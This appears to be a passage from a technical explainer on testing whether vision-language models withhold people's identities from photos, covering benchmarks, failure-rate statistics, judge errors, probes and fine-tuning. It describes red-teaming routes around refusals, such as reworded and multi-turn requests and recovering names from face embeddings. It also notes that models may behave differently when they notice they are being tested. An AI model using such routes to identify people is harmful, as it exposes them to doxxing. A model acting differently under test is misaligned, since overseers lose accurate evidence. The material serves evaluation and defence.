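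Combining the numbers into one score can hide the same problems. *Multi-PA* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) averages the share of sensitive questions a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. The best of the 27 models tested, Phi-3-vision, refused 70% of the sensitive questions and answered 65% of the harmless ones, for a score of 0.68. A model that refused only 36% of the sensitive questions but answered every harmless one would get the same score.

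A high refusal rate can also come from damage to the model's other abilities. *PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of altering photos so that VLMs would not reveal traits such as age and race. One method raised Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate on direct questions about these traits from 9.0% to 96.6%, but the model's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures fell from 63.1% to 31.4%.

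Xing and colleagues also found that, in the internal states of three models, the direction associated with refusing direct questions was nearly at right angles to the one associated with leaving traits out of descriptions. A developer could therefore improve one behaviour without improving the other, as GPT-4o's results on Kim and colleagues' PRISM test also suggest.

### Whose photos to use

Testing whether a model withholds names only works with people it can recognise. The tester must first find out who those people are, preferably using a version of the model from before refusal training. Shahgir and colleagues showed each model four pictures of each celebrity and asked who it was. They counted a celebrity as known to the model if it named them correctly at least once.

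The answers varied widely between models. InternVL3.5-14B recognised Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four pictures and Cristiano Ronaldo in one, but none of the other 18 celebrities tested. When it failed, it usually gave a wrong name rather than responding that it could not identify the person.

**Public figures** provide the main evidence on refusal because a model is most likely to know them. The test should include some who are only moderately well known, such as local politicians, in case the developer trained refusals mostly on the very famous. Celebrities can also give a rough upper limit on how well a model recognises ordinary people, as *MERLOT Reserve* (2022) argues. Its model named fewer than 11% of celebrities correctly, so it could presumably name very few private people from memory. That reasoning doesn't apply if the user supplies a reference photo or the model can search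 the web.

**Private people who have agreed to take part** are better for testing those cases. They can provide second photos for face matching and can say whether a clue in a picture points to them. They need to know that their photos will go to the company and possibly to a search engine. Using strangers would be hard to justify, since every failure would expose someone who had not agreed to the risk.

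**Fictitious people** with computer-generated faces carry no such risk. Since they have no real names, any name the model gives is invented. A tester who can train the model could teach it names for these faces and then apply the refusal training. The tester would then know exactly which names the model was withholding. But as with unlearning, results for invented people may not apply to real ones.

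### What PII-VisBench measured

Shahariar, Al Nazi and colleagues (2026), in *PII-VisBench*, tested whether a person's online presence affects how models protect them. (PII stands for personally identifiable information.) They chose 200 subjects in four groups of 50:

- High visibility: globally known figures.
- Medium visibility: people such as regional celebrities and academics.
- Low visibility: real people whose photos had few or no matches in a reverse image search.
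- Zero visibility: computer-generated faces.

For each face they asked about 20 details, from gender and name to home address and social security number. This gave 4,000 questions, which they put to 18 open models. The average results were:

| Visibility | Questions refused | Other replies that contained personal details |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60.6% | 9.1% |
| Medium | 62.4% | 8.9% |
| Low | 69.0% | 5.3% |
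| Zero | 66.4% | 6.5% |

For names alone, the models refused 47.0% of the time for the best-known group and 76.3% for the low-visibility group.

Shahariar and colleagues conclude that models are more cautious about people with little online presence. That may be partly right, but some of the apparent caution may be a failure to recognise the person. A model that doesn't recognise someone may output "I am unable to determine who this is", which their scoring could count as a refusal.

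InternVL3.5-8B refused about 80% of questions in every group, but Shahgir and colleagues found that it recognises hardly any celebrities. Its refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of whether it would withhold a name it knew.

Shahariar and colleagues also checked by hand 100 questions from each group, all about names or dates of birth. The models correctly answered seven in the high-visibility group, two in the medium group and none in the others. The benchmark is therefore better at measuring how readily models state private details than how often they reveal true ones. A made-up address can still harm someone, but it requires a different remedy from a memorized one.

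The test also limited replies to 20 tokens, so it would have missed a name that came later. It contained no requests to find or hide people, so it can't show whether the models that refused most would also refuse to blur a photo.

### How many requests are enough?

Suppose a tester asks a model to name people it knows, and it never does. If its true failure rate is *p* and the *n* requests are independent, the chance of this result is

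$$(1-p)^n$$

To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with the result, the tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*. For 3,000 requests,

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

If a model names no one in about 3,000 test requests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it names people in no more than about 0.1% of such requests. Dividing 3 by the number of requests gives almost the same answer, a shortcut known as the **rule of three**.

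Small tests can easily miss rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of handling 520 requests without failing.

Requests about the same person are not independent, however. If a model won't name a senator when asked "who is this?", it probably won't name her when asked "what is this woman called?" either. The usual correction divides the number of requests by the **design effect**. With *m* requests per person and a correlation ρ between their results, the effective number of requests is

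$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose a test makes 20 requests for each of 200 people, 4,000 in all, and the correlation between results for the same person is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 4,000 requests are equivalent to about 381 independent ones. If there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.8%, compared with 0.075% if all 4,000 were independent.

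Kaur warns that this correction is only an approximation and should not be used in formulas that assume independent trials. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from person to person, gives a limit of about 0.4% in this example. If the replies about each person were perfectly correlated, there would be only 200 separate results, and the limit would be about 1.5%.

Adding people therefore helps much more than rewording questions. With 1,000 people and four requests each, the total is still 4,000, but the effective number rises to 1,600 and the approximate limit falls to 0.19%.

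Testers also need to say what they are counting. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers could not estimate how often a user would receive a harmful reply.

Even a low failure rate can expose many people. If a model receives a million requests a day to name someone and refuses 98% of them, it answers 20,000. With a failure rate of 0.1%, it would still answer 1,000.

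These estimates apply only to requests like the ones in the test. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with real users' messages to chatbots, and found that the prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the messages. A photo test that only asked "who is this?" about sharp celebrity portraits would also differ from real use.

### Mistakes in scoring

Most testers have thousands of replies to score, so they use a program or another AI model as the judge, and the choice of judge can greatly change the result. Shahariar and colleagues used three judges to score Qwen2.5-7B's replies about the best-known people. A search for typical refusal phrases counted 57% of the replies as refusals, GPT-4.1-mini counted 28%, and Qwen3Guard, a model built for safety checks, counted 82%.

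All three judges had seemed reliable, agreeing with human ratings of 200 replies between 89.5% and 93.5% of the time. That sample was apparently too small, or too mixed, to show how badly the judges would disagree about one model. A tester should check the judge separately on each model.

Xing and colleagues count "cannot determine" as a refusal in their phrase search because either reply prevents disclosure. That is reasonable for testing what the user learns, but not for testing whether the model would withhold something it knows. The choice of judge also affected the measured refusal rate. After one intervention, InternVL3 refused 94.4% of questions about personal traits according to the phrase search, but 73.7% according to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

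A judge's small errors matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a model names people in 10 of 1,000 replies, and the judge correctly scores 95% of both the replies that name people and those that don't. It will flag about 9.5 real failures and 49.5 false ones, so a failure rate of 1% will look like 5.9%.

Checking for names is simpler. The tester knows who is in each photo, so a program can search the answer and the trajectory for that person's name, including nicknames and other spellings. People can then read the replies that the program flags, along with a random sample of the rest. They should record "won't say", "doesn't know", "wrong name" and "nonsense" separately.

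### Asking in other ways

The first test uses plain questions, but users won't always ask so directly. When Shahariar and colleagues reworded their questions, the share of non-refusals that contained personal details rose from 9.1% to 13.0% for the best-known people. For SmolVLM-2B, it rose from 10.3% to 27.4%. The test should vary the wording of its questions. It should also vary the language, because GPT-5 refused noticeably more often in Chinese than in English in Sun and colleagues' tests.

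Repeating the same request is also useful. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of replies even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as consistent as possible. A single refusal therefore doesn't show that the model will refuse the same request from the next user.

Some tests should be whole conversations. A user might ask for boxes around all the faces, then a description of each person, and then which of them is the branch secretary. The user never asks for a name, but the answers together could identify someone. If the product can search the web, the tester should leave search on and record every query and result. Wen and Li's AGENTDOXX study showed how much a test can miss if it checks only final answers.

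In the hardest tests, skilled people or other AI models try to get a name from the model by any means a determined user might, changing their approach after each failure. Kaur argues that a series of such attempts counts as one trial, even if there are a hundred of them, because each attempt depends on the last. An independent repeat has to start again, for example with a different tester.

A failed campaign means little unless the same approach works on a model known to be able to identify people. Kaur calls such a model a **positive control**, and the version from before refusal training could serve as one. Suppose testers would get a name from an unsafe model in 90% of campaigns and from an acceptably safe one in 10%. They would then fail nine times as often against the safe model, so one failed campaign would be fairly strong evidence of safety. If they rarely succeeded even against the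 control, failing against the finished model would prove very little.

Models may also behave differently when they notice they are being tested. Kaur points out that the positive control would then make the test look more informative than it is. To reduce this risk, testers can use ordinary phone photos, write requests the way real users do, and mix them with everyday tasks. They can also compare replies to an ordinary-looking request with replies to an obvious test question about the same photo. A large difference would suggest the test does not reflect normal use.

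### Is the skill missing or only withheld?

Even if a model never names anyone, its internal states may still contain identity information. A tester with access to those states usually checks this with a **probe**, a small classifier trained on them, much like the new networks that Wu and colleagues used to test their encoder. The tester trains the probe on some photos of each person and tests it on other photos of the same people.

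Photos from the same event must not appear in both the probe's training and test sets, or the probe might recognise the background instead of the person. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on construction sites, similarly keeps paired images in the same set. It also notes that a successful probe shows that information is available in the model, but not that the model uses it.

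Shahgir and colleagues used a simpler method to test for face-matching ability. They compared a model's internal states for one face with its states for four candidate faces and picked the candidate with the most similar states. With unfamiliar faces, the best-performing layer of Qwen3-VL-2B gave the right match 70.8% of the time. When they asked the model directly, it was right only 41.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A tester who relied only on the model's answers would have greatly underestimated how well it could distinguish faces.

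Internal data can reveal a person's name even when no names are attached to it. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) describes converting the output of face recognition software into the form used by general vision-language models with one linear transformation, which was enough to recover names. A company that lets customers download face embeddings therefore can't rely on its chatbot's refusals to protect the people whose faces they encode.

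Fine-tuning is a more direct test because it can show what a model could do with a little more training. Shahgir and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B to match abstract squiggles, and its score on matching unfamiliar faces rose from 41.1% to 60.4%. The training included no faces, so the model probably already had much of the ability.

To apply this to names, the tester could split the people into two groups, as Ko and colleagues did in their unlearning tests. For example, the tester would take 100 celebrities whom the model knew before refusal training, fine-tune the finished model to name 50 of them, and test it on the other 50. The tester should do the same with a model that never learned the celebrities' names, to show how many it gets right by guessing.

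If fine-tuning doesn't bring the names back, that is good evidence that the model has lost them, but not proof.

### What each level of access can establish

| Access | What a tester can learn | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the current product responds to the requests tried | Whether a refusal hides knowledge, and what the model does out of sight |
| Internal access | What the reasoning, searches and internal states contain, and how the model behaved before refusal training | Whether a better probe or more training would recover more |
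| Open weights | Whether refusals survive fine-tuning by other people | How a hosted product with its own filters behaves |

Testers can show that a product fails using only its public interface, since one correct name given in answer to a photo is enough. They can also use the interface to put a statistical limit on the failure rate. It is much less useful for finding out what a model has learned, though some methods exist. *NAMESAKES* (2026) describes a test of whether an image generator has learned what a named person looks like, which needs neither the model's internals nor reference photos. A VLM that refuses to discuss someone's identity gives the tester less evidence. As Zhang, Cao and colleagues note, tests for memorised training data usually require access to that data or to the model's internal states.

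Internal access can mean different things, so auditors should report exactly what the company provided. An auditor who can read an agent's searches can detect leakage. But if they can't run the earlier version of the model, they may be unable to tell whether the model is refusing to identify someone or doesn't know who the person is. The company also has to provide the same model, instructions and tools that customers use.

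If a model's weights are open, anyone can run every test that depends on the model itself, and the results stay valid for that copy. But other people may retrain the model, and a low identification rate in the original is weak evidence of how often the retrained versions identify people.

A hosted product needs retesting after each update, including changes to its search tools or standing instructions. Shahariar and colleagues found that the average refusal rate for the best-known people fell from 90.4% for InternVL3-8B to 79.8% for InternVL3.5-8B. A change that large is easy to detect, but smaller ones take more requests. Kaur calculates that reliably distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 3,700 independent requests to each version.

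The tester should keep some photos private so that the developer can't train the model on them, and should check again whom the model recognises when there is a new version.
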